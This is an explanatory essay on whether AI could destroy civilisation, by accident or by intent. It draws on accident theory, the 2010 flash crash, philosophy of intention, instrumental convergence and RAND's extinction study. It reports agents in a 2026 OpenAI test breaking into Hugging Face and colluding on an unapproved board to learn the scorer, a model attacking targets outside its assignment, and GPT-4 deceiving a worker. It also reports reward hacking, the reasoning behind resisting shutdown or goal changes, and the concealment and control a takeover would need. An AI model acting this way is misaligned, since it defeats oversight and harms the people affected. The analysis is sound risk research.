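In March 1979 the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant stopped. A relief valve opened to let pressure out of the reactor, then stuck open. A control-room light went off when the valve was sent the signal to close, whether or not it had closed, so the operators thought it was shut. Cooling water was escaping, but the operators inferred from their instruments that the reactor had too much of it and cut back the emergency supply. About half of the core melted. Each fault was small, but the operators could not see how the faults had combined.

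Perrow thought accidents like this were bound to happen in systems with two properties. *Interactive complexity* means that parts of the system can affect one another in ways its designers did not plan and its operators cannot follow at the time. *Tight coupling* means that each step leads quickly to the next, with little room to pause or try something else. A nuclear power station has both properties. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a problem in one department rarely spreads before somebody deals with it, while a dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple.

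He also thought such systems were hard to manage, because their complexity requires people on the spot who are free to improvise, while their tight coupling requires strict procedures set in advance, and an organisation cannot easily have both. Adding safety devices helps with the faults engineers have thought of, but it also gives the system more parts that can interact.

The political scientist Scott Sagan applied the theory to American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He had expected their good safety record to count against Perrow, but in the archives he found a long series of near misses, including false alarms. On 26 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the Air Force test-fired a long-range missile from Vandenberg in California. It had scheduled the test before the crisis and went ahead even though crews had since put nuclear warheads on other missiles at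 the same base. A Soviet observer might not have known whether the missile was armed.

Another of Sagan's cases shows how a safeguard can create a danger. The Air Force kept a bomber circling near its early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland so that, if communications failed, the crew could check whether the base was still there. In January 1968 one of these aircraft, carrying four hydrogen bombs, caught fire and crashed on the sea ice about 12 kilometres from the base. If it had hit the base, commanders might have lost the radar and the aircraft at once, as they would have expected in a Soviet attack.

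Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, had come to more hopeful conclusions. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power station, all of which looked like Perrow's dangerous systems but had very few serious accidents. These *high-reliability organisations* trained constantly, kept backups, rewarded people for reporting mistakes and let junior staff stop an operation, such as a landing on a carrier. La Porte and Rochlin replied to Perrow and Sagan that they had claimed only that some of these organisations do much better than Perrow's theory would suggest, not that they could rule out accidents.

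The two schools are hard to test against each other. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure complexity or coupling, and Perrow himself attributed several famous disasters, including the gas leak at Bhopal, to ordinary mismanagement. The nuclear record, about 80 years without an accidental war, is also too short to decide much. If the annual probability of such a war were p and every year independent, the chance of this record would be (1 − p)^80, which falls below 5% only when p is above about 3.7%. The record is therefore good evidence against an annual risk of one in ten, but it is too short to distinguish a risk of one in a hundred from one in ten thousand.

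High reliability also depends on practice. Carrier crews learn from small mistakes over thousands of aircraft landings, but nobody can rehearse a real nuclear crisis that way.

### The flash crash of 2010

The clearest example so far of what interacting algorithms can do at speed comes from the stock market. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and then recovered most of the loss, all within about half an hour. The two federal market regulators published an account that September.

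At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell, in each minute, a number equal to 9% of the contracts that the whole market had traded in the minute before:

contracts to sell now = 0.09 × contracts traded in the last minute

It ignored price. After a minute with 20,000 trades, it would try to sell 1,800 contracts, and after a minute with 60,000, it would try to sell 5,400. That would have been reasonable if heavy trading had meant there were plenty of buyers.

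Much of the buying, however, came from high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second and avoid holding anything for long. They soon started selling the fund's contracts, often to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their holdings grew by only about 200. This trading raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster as real demand disappeared. Prices of individual shares then fell too, a few of them to a cent, as other firms' systems shut down or withdrew their offers. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was almost 1,000 points, or about 9%, below the previous day's close.

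The algorithms were simple by present standards, and nobody had programmed them to cause a crash. The exchange that ran the futures market disputed how much the fund's order had mattered. In 2015 American prosecutors also charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London who had tried to move prices by placing large orders he meant to cancel, and he later pleaded guilty. Sarao intended to deceive other traders, but he was trying to make money from small price movements, so his intention could have helped start the crash without explaining its size.

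At 2:45:28 the exchange's computers automatically paused futures trading for five seconds. Buyers came back and prices began to rise. Afterwards the exchanges and the industry regulator cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices.

Several things that made this recovery possible would be missing in a war. An exchange can stop everyone trading on it at once and cancel trades afterwards, but no body has the authority to stop two hostile armies, and deaths can't be reversed. The companies whose shares fell were worth about as much at three o'clock as at two, so buyers had good reason to return. But if a state fires missiles because it wrongly believes its enemy is attacking, the enemy then has a real attack to answer, and its retaliation makes the false belief true.

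Mistakes do not always lead to war. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile that landed in Pakistan, and Pakistan protested but did not fire back. The missile carried no warhead and killed nobody, and officials had time to find out what had happened, which Perrow would call loose coupling. The comparison with markets should worry people most where AI would shorten that time, and automatic retaliation would eliminate it.

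### From one failure to collapse

The flash crash did not ruin the economy, and most software failures do far less damage. Anyone who argues that AI could cause collapse by accident therefore has to explain how a failure would grow. Sienicki and Sienicki address this in their October 2026 analysis, holding that danger requires no malice but being strict about its other requirements. A system might seek resources or resist interruption only because doing so helped with its task. People might misuse a system that works perfectly, or connect an unreliable one to something important. None of these possibilities shows that the damage would reach the scale of a civilisation.

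They describe a sequence in which an AI system contributes to a hazardous process, the process has real-world effects, those effects spread widely, attempts to stop them fail, and a civilisation-scale catastrophe follows. Preservation and recovery must also fail for their most extreme outcomes, such as extinction, to occur. Each transition needs separate evidence. In the flash crash, the effects spread through the markets in minutes, but the attempt to stop them worked.

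If every step is necessary, the probability of collapse by a given route is a product:

P(collapse) = P(failure) × P(spread | failure) × P(no effective response | spread) × P(collapse | no effective response)

Suppose, for illustration, that each of the last three probabilities is one in ten. One failure in a thousand would then lead to collapse, and with a hundred independent failures a year, the chance of at least one collapse would be almost 10% a year. The steps may also have a common cause. A war, for example, could both spread the damage and prevent governments from cooperating to contain it. Estimating each step in isolation would then understate the risk. Sienicki and Sienicki give no probabilities. Their paper is useful mainly as a list of what a convincing argument would have to include, since existing accounts of accidental collapse usually describe the failure in much more detail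 than the later steps.

Others think the argument fails at its later steps. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, compares AI with electricity and the internet, which spread over decades. They expect the companies that build and use AI to prevent most accidents, because unreliable systems are bad for business, and they want safety regulation to fill the gaps. An organisation would normally test a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, it would soon be returned to its designers, long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

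Their main example is self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and became the leader, whereas Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They also describe ways of limiting damage without a person approving every action, such as giving a system access only to what it needs and fitting circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a threshold. The five-second pause in 2010 was one such circuit breaker. Perrow would probably have agreed that it helped, since it loosened the coupling.

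Narayanan and Kapoor say their optimism could prove wrong in three ways. Competition might be so intense that companies or governments neglect safety. A very large company might do catastrophic damage before its carelessness put it out of business. Or a system might escape from a minor user and copy itself, which they consider speculative. The OpenAI model that got out of its test environment in July 2026 is some evidence that even a leading developer can fail to contain a system, though the damage was far from catastrophic. The reply *AI is not normal technology* objects to a more basic step in their reasoning. It accepts that the effects of AI may well arrive gradually at first, but argues that this doesn't mean they will keep resembling those of earlier technologies.

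The strongest evidence for the normal-technology view comes from industries such as aviation, where accidents were frequent enough to learn from and small enough to survive. Manufacturers could redesign an aircraft after a crash, and regulators could ground it. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not unsafe nuclear power stations, because the harm from an unsafe power station falls mostly on the country that runs it. They leave out military AI, which they say involves secret capabilities and its own dynamics. That is reasonable for an essay about the economy, but their case for containment therefore does not cover nuclear war, the best-studied way an accident could lead to collapse.

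## Whether AI systems can intend anything

The third premise of the no-intention argument is that AI systems intend nothing. Whether that is true depends on what an intention is. Some philosophers define intentions by their role in planning. Others attribute them to anything whose behaviour becomes predictable if we assume it has them, and still others think that only a conscious or living being can intend anything.

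### What an intention might be

Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) is the best-known account of intentions as parts of plans. Bratman began with the difference between intending and wanting. A woman may want to spend Friday in Rome and also want to spend it at home, but she cannot sensibly intend both. Once she intends to go to Rome, she stops asking whether to go unless something changes. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) describes this as a filter. An agent with an intention considers only the actions that fit what it has already decided, instead of reconsidering every possible action at every moment.

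Her intention then affects what she does in several ways. She has to plan the trip, which includes booking a flight and finding somebody to feed the cat. She turns down a dinner invitation for Friday. If the airline cancels her flight, she looks for another. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) lists roles like these for intentions and adds, following Bratman, that agents need not intend every side effect they expect.

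According to *Acting with AI* (2026), Bratman also holds that intentions should be consistent with one another and with the agent's beliefs, and that they should last long enough to coordinate later actions while remaining open to revision. These standards include nothing about feelings or a biological body, and computer scientists have used Bratman's ideas for decades. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) calls intention a contested term in the field. It lists some definitions based on goals that persist over time and others based on *instrumental goals*, which an agent pursues only because they help it achieve another goal.

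Daniel Dennett required less of an agent. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. The first is to calculate from its physical make-up, as an engineer can. The second is to assume it will work as designed, as people do when they set an alarm clock. The third is to treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and expect it to act accordingly. Someone playing against a chess computer cannot trace its circuits between moves, but can predict that it will take an undefended queen by assuming that it wants to win.

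Dennett held that if we can predict something's behaviour reliably and in detail by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, then it really does have them, and no further fact about its inner life could show otherwise. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) works in the same tradition but treats intentionality as a structure inside the machine that produces correct outputs. An observer only detects this structure.

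Many philosophers find this too generous. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rule book. People pass in questions in Chinese, he matches symbols to symbols by the rules, and he passes out answers as good as a native speaker's without understanding any of it. Searle concluded that running a program cannot be enough for understanding, or for any state of mind that is about something, and that anything with a mind would need causal powers equal to those of a brain. The lines on a map are about a coastline only because people use them that way, and Searle thought the same of the symbols in a computer.

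Hans Jonas and, later, Evan Thompson tied purpose to life. In their view, an organism has a stake in what happens because it must keep feeding and repairing itself or die, whereas a computer loses nothing if it stops halfway through a task.

Searle's critics replied that the understanding might belong to the whole room rather than to the man. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rule book, so that the system was all inside him, and still know no Chinese. Neither side has persuaded the other in more than forty years, and researchers have no accepted test for consciousness in a machine.

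### Groups as agents

People routinely attribute intentions to armies, governments and companies, though few believe that a company has feelings. This is awkward for the view that intention requires consciousness. Christian List and Philip Pettit defend attributing intentions to groups in *Group Agency* (2011). They count a group as an agent if it acts on something like beliefs and desires of its own.

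A sceptic might answer that a group's intentions are just those of its members. List and Pettit's main argument against this comes from a puzzle about voting. Suppose three generals must decide whether to attack an enemy's missiles. They agree to attack if and only if the enemy is preparing to fire and an attack would destroy the missiles in time.

| | Is the enemy preparing to fire? | Would an attack work? | Attack? |
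|---|---|---|---|
| General A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| General B | Yes | No | No |
| General C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each general's views are consistent, but a majority accepts each reason for attacking while a majority rejects the attack. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no procedure can guarantee consistent results for every set of opinions if it treats all members alike and decides every question by the same rule, using only the votes on that question. The generals can avoid the inconsistency by voting only on the two reasons and drawing the conclusion from the results. They will then order an attack that two of the three oppose, so a group can intend something that most of its members do not.

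If List and Pettit are right, an agent need not be conscious as a whole. This only partly supports the case for machine intention, because every group they discuss consists of conscious people, while an AI system may have no consciousness at any level.

### Five cases

None of these philosophers gave a verdict on every case in the table below, so some of the entries extend their views.

| Case | Bratman | Dennett | Consciousness or a living body | List and Pettit |
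|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No. It has no plans. | Barely. "It wants the room at 20°C" adds nothing to the wiring diagram. | No | Barely, if at all |
| Homing missile | No. It corrects its course but cannot adopt or drop a plan. | Yes, within a narrow range | No | Yes, of a very simple kind |
| Army | Yes, through its orders and war plans | Yes | Only its members intend anything | Yes, if its procedures keep its aims consistent |
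| Chatbot answering one question | Doubtful. Any plan ends with the reply. | Partly. Expecting it to be helpful predicts a good deal. | No, if a living body is necessary; otherwise unknown | Doubtful |
| AI agent on a long task | Largely yes. It can keep, follow and repair a plan. | Yes | No, if a living body is necessary; otherwise unknown | Yes, while the task lasts |

In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) describe agency as a profile of seven capacities, each of which comes in degrees: representing the world, having goals, attaching expected values to actions, choosing between them, planning, learning from surprises, and doing all this without outside control. They think that whether something is an agent usually shouldn't be treated as a yes-or-no question. A sponge larva cannot plan, but it can swim towards light and find somewhere to settle. A robot vacuum cleaner that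 maps a room and checks for dust is similarly limited. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that either is an agent, as long as we remember how little it can do. Today's AI agents have these capacities to a much greater degree. People still set most of their final goals, but the systems choose many of the steps.

The last row of the table matters most for the no-intention argument. An AI agent repairing a large program may write a list of steps, run tests, abandon an approach that fails and return to the list. It may depend on written notes to keep to its plan, so anyone who altered the notes could change the plan, but the same is true of a forgetful person who relies on a diary.

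The conclusion follows only if "intention" means the same thing in premises 2 and 3. Premise 2 is plausible because organised destruction takes planning. Somebody has to hold an aim for a long time, reject whatever conflicts with it and find another route when one fails, which are the roles of intention Bratman described. But premise 3 is safest if intention requires consciousness or a living body. Defenders who use the conscious sense in both premises have to explain why a system that could plan, persist and adapt without consciousness would be unable to organise destruction.

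### The case that machines have no will

Jobst Landgrebe, a mathematician who founded an AI company, and Barry Smith have the most ambitious argument for premise 3. It has four steps:

1. A computer can do only what a mathematical model describes.
2. The human mind is part of a *complex system*, whose parts depend on one another, which keeps evolving, and which never settles into equilibrium.
3. Mathematics can model such systems only in part.
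4. Therefore no computer can reproduce everything the mind does.

Landgrebe and Smith (2023) argue in *Why machines do not understand* that machines will never have a will, because nobody can model one mathematically. Building on Searle, they also argue that a written sentence preserves only traces of what its author meant, in the choice and order of its words. In their view, a language model learns those patterns without the meaning, which a human reader has to supply.

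Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, support the third step with the idea of *ergodicity*. In an ergodic process, the average over a single long history equals the average over all possible histories. They illustrate its absence with a gamble that multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability, in every round:

average growth over all players = ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05

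typical growth for one player = √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.95

After 100 rounds, the average over all possible outcomes is about 130 times the original stake, because a few players become very rich. The typical player has about 0.5% of the stake left. This gamble is easy to model, but Landgrebe and Smith think human behaviour is non-ergodic in ways nobody can model. A learning system relies on the future resembling its training data, and in their view human affairs never resemble the past closely enough.

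Landgrebe and Smith agree that the mind is physical, but they reject the objection that a powerful enough computer could therefore simulate a brain. They argue that nobody could obtain the equations and the starting state for its roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles. They also criticise the tests that AI companies use to show progress, but they concede that flawed tests do not prove general intelligence impossible, and that models make progress on better ones.

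Even if all four steps are correct, they show only that a machine cannot copy a human mind. Filling the roles Bratman assigns to intention is far less demanding. Landgrebe and Smith would object that this defines intention too loosely, like defining flight as moving in the air and then jumping up and down to prove that one can fly. The comparison is a fair warning about words like "understand", but it carries less weight in an argument about danger, which depends on whether the system can carry out the plan.

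The University at Buffalo describes an argument that human intentions lie behind every application of AI, including "intentions to produce random outputs". That example counts against the argument. If somebody runs a program to get a random number and it produces a seven, the person intended to get a number, but nobody intended the seven. Human intentions can explain why a system exists and is running without explaining each thing it does.

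One can also accept everything Landgrebe and Smith believe about the limits of machines and still doubt that machines will never rule, because people might come to depend on automated systems so completely that they stop checking them. In June 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston, and the cable to its satellite-navigation antenna came loose. The navigation system had no will, but it determined the ship's course for more than thirty hours because the officers trusted the increasingly wrong position it gave. The ship then ran aground off Nantucket.

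Other sceptics focus on motives. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that intelligence does not produce a drive to dominate. They argued that humans have this drive because natural selection favoured it among social animals competing for mates and food, and that AI systems have no such history. Steven Pinker similarly argued in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that intelligence is the ability to find means to an end and does not supply the end itself. On this view, a machine would want to dominate only if people built it to.

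In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Boudry argues that the word "goal" covers two things. Evolved creatures have drives they cannot give up, tied to a sense of self and the will to survive, whereas AI systems have narrow targets that depend on context and do nothing unless someone prompts them. He applies the same distinction to deception. A moth whose wings imitate something else doesn't know what it is doing, but its genes spread if the deception works. A language model that misleads a user gains nothing comparable, so he thinks it only appears to deceive.

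The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, told another critic that engineers inside the leading AI companies talk about their models' motivations because such talk "is useful and predictive". Dennett would have accepted that as a sufficient reason to talk this way. Boudry thinks the group missed the critic's point that a single AI system might have no coherent set of goals. Boudry accepts that programs that copied themselves and competed over many generations could evolve real drives, and he supports a ban on releasing such programs.

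### Huemer's argument from narrow paths

Before publishing "I, for One, Welcome Our Robot Overlords" in *AI & Society* in 2025, the philosopher Michael Huemer wrote a blog post, *How Much Should You Freak out About AI?*, that gives AI's lack of desires as a reason not to worry much about human extinction. He updates Searle's Chinese room by filling the book with 175 billion numbers. A person inside multiplies and adds for a million years, then passes out the encoded reply to a prompt without understanding the prompt or the reply. Since a chatbot does only the same arithmetic, Huemer sees no good evidence that it has mental states, including desires.

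To kill everyone, a machine would need a very complicated plan, with a response to each thing people did to save themselves. Only a tiny fraction of the actions open to it would carry out such a plan. A machine without desires would have to take those actions by accident, through a programming error or some unusual input, which Huemer thinks is extremely unlikely. Real failures look different. An Uber self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in March 2018 because it failed to brake as she pushed a bicycle across a road, not because it was chasing her.

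The argument's weak step is its assumption that a machine without desires could follow a narrow path only by accident. A chess program finds its way to checkmate through an enormous number of losing moves while its opponent tries to stop it, and we can expect it to win without believing that it has desires in the ordinary human sense. One of Huemer's readers made much the same point about AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself. The remaining doubt is whether training would produce a system that searches for plans in the whole world as effectively as AlphaZero does on a board, since chess has fixed rules and a program can play millions of practice games.

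Huemer also considers machines with real desires, and expects people to make them benevolent. He notes that humans have not tried to exterminate ants. But he accepts that a computer error in a military system might start a war. He regards people as the greater threat, because some would certainly cause human extinction if they had an easy way to do it.

### Power as a means to other goals

Pinker's view that intelligence does not supply goals is close to a premise held by the people he criticises. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this premise the *orthogonality thesis* in a 2012 paper: almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Pinker infers that a machine would have no reason to seek power unless somebody gave it one, whereas Bostrom infers that it might seek power whatever its final goal was.

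Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a robot that only plays chess could have reasons to resist being switched off and to acquire computers, though it neither hates anyone nor enjoys power. If it is good enough at planning, it can work out that it will win no games after it is switched off, and that more computers would help it play better. Bostrom later generalised this into the *instrumental convergence thesis*, which holds that a few instrumental goals, such as survival and acquiring resources, are useful for a very wide range of final goals.

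Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of a system whose goal is to prove theorems. Such a system could use money to pay for computers or research assistants. They stress that the argument does not assume consciousness or human-like desires. The argument therefore works against Zador and LeCun even if everything they claim about evolution is true. Torres (2017), in *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*, similarly answered Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, that the danger comes from goals that don't match human ones and does not require a machine with the psychology of an alpha male.

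A toy calculation shows why so many goals point the same way. Suppose that a system can either let people switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or keep running and choose among n others. If its goal ranks all n + 1 outcomes at random, then:

P(its favourite outcome requires it to keep running) = n / (n + 1)

With nine outcomes to choose from, that is 90%. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved more general results of this kind in 2021.

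Similar reasoning suggests that a system would protect its goal. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* describes agents that choose whichever action a has the highest expected utility, where U(o) is the score the goal gives to an outcome o:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

If an engineer offers to replace an agent's scoring rule, U, with a different one, the agent uses U to evaluate the offer. For example, a theorem-proving system would prove fewer theorems if it started to prefer poetry, so the change scores badly under its current rule.

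Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher, put numbers on the whole argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He estimated a 65% chance that capable, planning AI systems will be possible and affordable by 2070, and an 80% chance that people will have strong incentives to build them. He gave 40% to its being much harder to build such systems without unwanted power-seeking than to build attractive ones that have it. He then gave 65% to some of them seeking power on a very damaging scale, 40% to this growing until humanity loses power altogether, and 95% to that being an existential catastrophe. Each estimate assumes that the earlier steps have happened:

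0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

He later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The numbers are his own judgements, but they make it easy to see which step a critic rejects.

Instrumental convergence does not show that AI systems have goals. Carlsmith thinks designers will build goal-directed systems because such systems are useful, and that training may produce them even when nobody intends it. Eric Drexler, an engineer, thinks people can and should build very capable AI without such goals. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) points out that a system can be goal-directed enough to be valuable without pursuing one fixed aim whatever the consequences.

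It also does not show that real systems will have typical goals. The toy calculation uses a random goal, whereas training selects one. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel made this objection in 2015. Bales and colleagues think people on both sides of the debate should pay more attention to the goals that future systems are likely to have. A system that has to book a flight by noon could in theory make use of a power station, but it would gain almost nothing and might miss the deadline. Some instrumental goals are doubtful even in theory. The legal scholar Peter Salib argues that an AI system might avoid improving itself, because it could not be sure that its improved successor would have the same goals.

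But training does not always select the goal that designers intended. Bales and colleagues describe a system that received points in a boat-racing game and learned to steer in circles collecting them instead of winning the race. In another case, researchers trained a system to gather virtual apples and avoid monsters. It learned to collect shields, and kept collecting them where there were no monsters. These are small failures in games, but they count against Boudry's view that AI systems want nothing beyond what people programmed into them.

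Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon accept that skill at finding means to an end can serve any end, but they think that a system intelligent enough to threaten humanity would also be able to reflect on its goals and would revise the bad ones. Bales and colleagues reply that many intelligent people in history threatened millions of others and never changed their minds.

Seeking power is different from seeking destruction. Omohundro's robot has a reason to take computers that other people need, but no reason to want those people dead. If it ruined those people, the harm would be a means to an end or a side effect, as with the flooding of the Yellow River. The argument also does not establish whether a system that sought power would get enough of it to bring down a civilisation.

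### What AI agents did in 2026

For a long time these disputes relied only on games and thought experiments. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published its findings that August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). The test involved about 1,200 agents that should have had no contact with one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board nobody had approved, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that their main motive seemed to be learning how the test's scoring program worked, more than stealing the answers.

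Kaplan had attributed the break-in to OpenAI's instructions, not to any goals of the model's own. METR's findings make that harder to maintain. The instructions explain why the agents were attacking computers at all, but not the message board or the interest in the scorer. The attack also fits poorly with Huemer's picture of machine failure because, unlike a car failing to brake, it took many coordinated steps.

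On Bratman's account, the agents probably did intend to find out about the scorer. They kept to an aim over several days, shared information about how to achieve it and treated the break-in as a means of doing so. They also clearly qualify on Dennett's account, because someone who assumed that they wanted a high score could have predicted their interest in how the scorer worked. On List and Pettit's account, the 700 may also have formed a single agent together, but they would have needed some way of reaching and keeping common aims as well as exchanging messages.

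Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues proposed a more exact test in 2024. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had that outcome been certain anyway. In the Hugging Face case, suppose OpenAI had given the agents a full description of the scorer at the start. If they would not have attacked then, they intended to learn about the scorer. Engineers could in principle run that experiment, but no one can run a comparable one for consciousness.

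The UK AI Security Institute has measured how often models take steps that nobody has authorised. In its tests, an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol (The Next Web, *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, September 2026). The attacks took place entirely in simulation, with OpenAI's filters for dangerous cyber requests switched off, so these are not rates for ordinary use. The gap between the two models may also reflect skill as much as inclination, because the institute counted only completed attacks.

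None of these agents was aiming at destruction. The Hugging Face agents were apparently trying to get information about a test, and they treated a company's security as an obstacle. If intending means planning, this behaviour is evidence against premise 3, but it is not evidence that an AI system has ever intended mass harm. Someone who believes that intention requires consciousness or a living body can still maintain that the agents intended nothing, although Hugging Face had to deal with the break-in regardless.

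## What an AI system would need to destroy civilisation by itself

An AI system that aimed to destroy civilisation would still need the means to do it. In April 2023 an anonymous user set up ChaosGPT, an AI agent that ran on an OpenAI model, and gave it a list of goals that included destroying humanity. It searched the web for the most powerful nuclear bomb ever made, asked a second AI agent for help and was refused, and posted on Twitter about how destructive humans are. It got no further, but agents have become far more capable since then.

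### RAND's search for a route to extinction

In May 2025 Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of RAND, an American research organisation, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a study of what AI would need to cause human extinction. Vermeer, who led the team, also described the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. Forecasters often put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at between 0 and 10%, but the team doubted that such figures were much use to policymakers. It instead tried to refute the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread.

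The team asked whether an AI system could kill everyone, not whether it would try. It worked out how an AI might exploit three dangers that people often regard as threats to the human species: nuclear war, disease and climate change.

Nuclear war did not meet the test, because the team expected some people to survive the explosions, the fallout and the nuclear winter even if an AI system launched every warhead in the world. The fires would put less ash into the air than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs did, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland.

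Disease was harder to dismiss. Vermeer thinks that a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species, which sets a very high bar. With a world population of about 8.2 billion, a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave:

8.2 billion × 0.0001 = 820,000 survivors

To leave only 4,000 people alive, an AI would have to kill all but one person in every two million. The RAND team thought a combination of engineered pathogens could probably come close to that, but isolated communities would shut themselves off, and the AI would have to reach them some other way. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report's conclusion that the team could not tell whether this was a likely extinction risk and could not rule it out.

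Ordinary climate change also failed the test, since people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for centuries. The team concluded that someone who released enough of them could make the planet uninhabitable, and called this a true extinction threat and a possible refutation of its hypothesis. In a passage quoted by The Sociable, it admitted that it was unclear how AI would be instrumental in this.

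Of the three dangers, only nuclear war clearly fits the hypothesis. The word "conclusively" also makes the hypothesis harder to reject, because a scenario that the team could neither confirm nor rule out does not refute it. Vermeer concludes that it would be very hard, though not impossible, for an AI to cause extinction.

### The four requirements

The team concluded that an AI system would need four things to cause extinction.

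The system would need human extinction as its *objective*. According to Vermeer, none of the scenarios could happen by accident, because survivors would adapt and something would have to keep pursuing them. For extinction, this supports the second premise of the no-intention argument, even on its strict reading, but it doesn't support the third. Vermeer thinks somebody could plausibly create an AI that met all four requirements, perhaps without meaning to.

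It would need *control of physical systems*, such as chemical plants or the means to launch weapons. Hackers have occasionally gained such control. In 2014 the German government reported that attackers had moved from a steelworks' office network into its control systems and badly damaged the plant. But the disease and gas scenarios both depend on production, and damaging a plant is much easier than making it produce something its owners do not want. An AI would need human workers or general-purpose robots for that production.

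An AI system would need human help, and it would need to conceal its plan for as long as the plan took. The helpers need not share its aim, or even know about it. Most of the people who worked on the Manhattan Project did not know they were making a bomb. In a 2023 test, GPT-4, working with help from researchers, claimed to have poor eyesight to get a freelance worker to solve a puzzle designed to keep out computer programs. However, running a secret industry would be much harder than getting help with one small task.

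Some large projects can stay secret much longer than others. The Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of people on biological weapons after signing a 1972 treaty that banned them, and other governments did not learn the scale of the programme until a scientist defected in 1989. Gases are harder to hide because they mix into air that anyone can sample. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and a year later a team traced much of the increase to eastern China. The factories responsible had released only a tiny fraction of the amount of gas that RAND's scenario would require.

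Finally, it would need *to survive without people*. If it killed most of humanity, the power stations and data centres it ran on would stop, and it would still have to find the survivors.

Sienicki and Sienicki list different conditions for an AI system to cause a catastrophe autonomously: capability, autonomy, access, persistence, strategic competence and weak safeguards. They do not treat the list as a universal checklist. It omits RAND's first requirement because they think a system pursuing some other objective could also cause a catastrophe. It also includes the state of the defences, which RAND's list covers only indirectly. Defences matter because the same AI system might fail against a well-guarded laboratory but succeed against a careless one.

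### Which requirements collapse would remove

RAND's team deliberately excluded collapse. Vermeer writes that a global catastrophe or the collapse of society "was not enough for us". That was a reasonable way to test claims about extinction, but it did not assess the risk of collapse. Industry estimates of the probability of "doom" can obscure the difference because, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some people mean extinction, while others include collapse or a loss of control over society.

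To cause collapse, an AI system would not need to keep running without people or hunt for survivors. It could stop working along with everything else.

An AI system could destroy civilisation without aiming to do so. The RAND team argued that extinction would require an agent that intended it, because only such an agent would go on to kill the survivors, but a nuclear war could cause civilisation to collapse as a side effect. An AI system that aimed only to win a war for its operators might therefore be enough, as might a system with no aims that made a mistake.

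Physical control still matters, but the AI would need less of it if it could damage systems that people depend on or influence those who already hold weapons, because it would not have to make anything. The RAND team considered one such case, in which an AI deceives officials with false messages or manipulated data. The AI's access to launch systems would depend on how each state guards them.

An AI system that issued a false warning of attack would need to conceal the deception only until somebody acted on the warning, whereas one that secretly made enough gas to heat the planet would need to conceal its work for years.

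The gap between civilisational collapse and extinction may also be narrower than RAND's test implies. According to the report, as quoted by The Sociable, a collapsed society would be far more vulnerable to the next natural disaster, so extinction could follow even from a catastrophe that left a viable population. No agent would then have to survive to kill the remaining people. The team also thought that a hostile actor might combine several methods, none of which would have to reach everybody. These possibilities weaken the claim that an AI would need all four things, even to cause extinction.

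### Means that nobody has thought of

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on such risks, objected in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that the RAND team gave no reason why a future AI would limit itself to these three methods. In its view, the team was trying to predict what something much more intelligent than itself would do.

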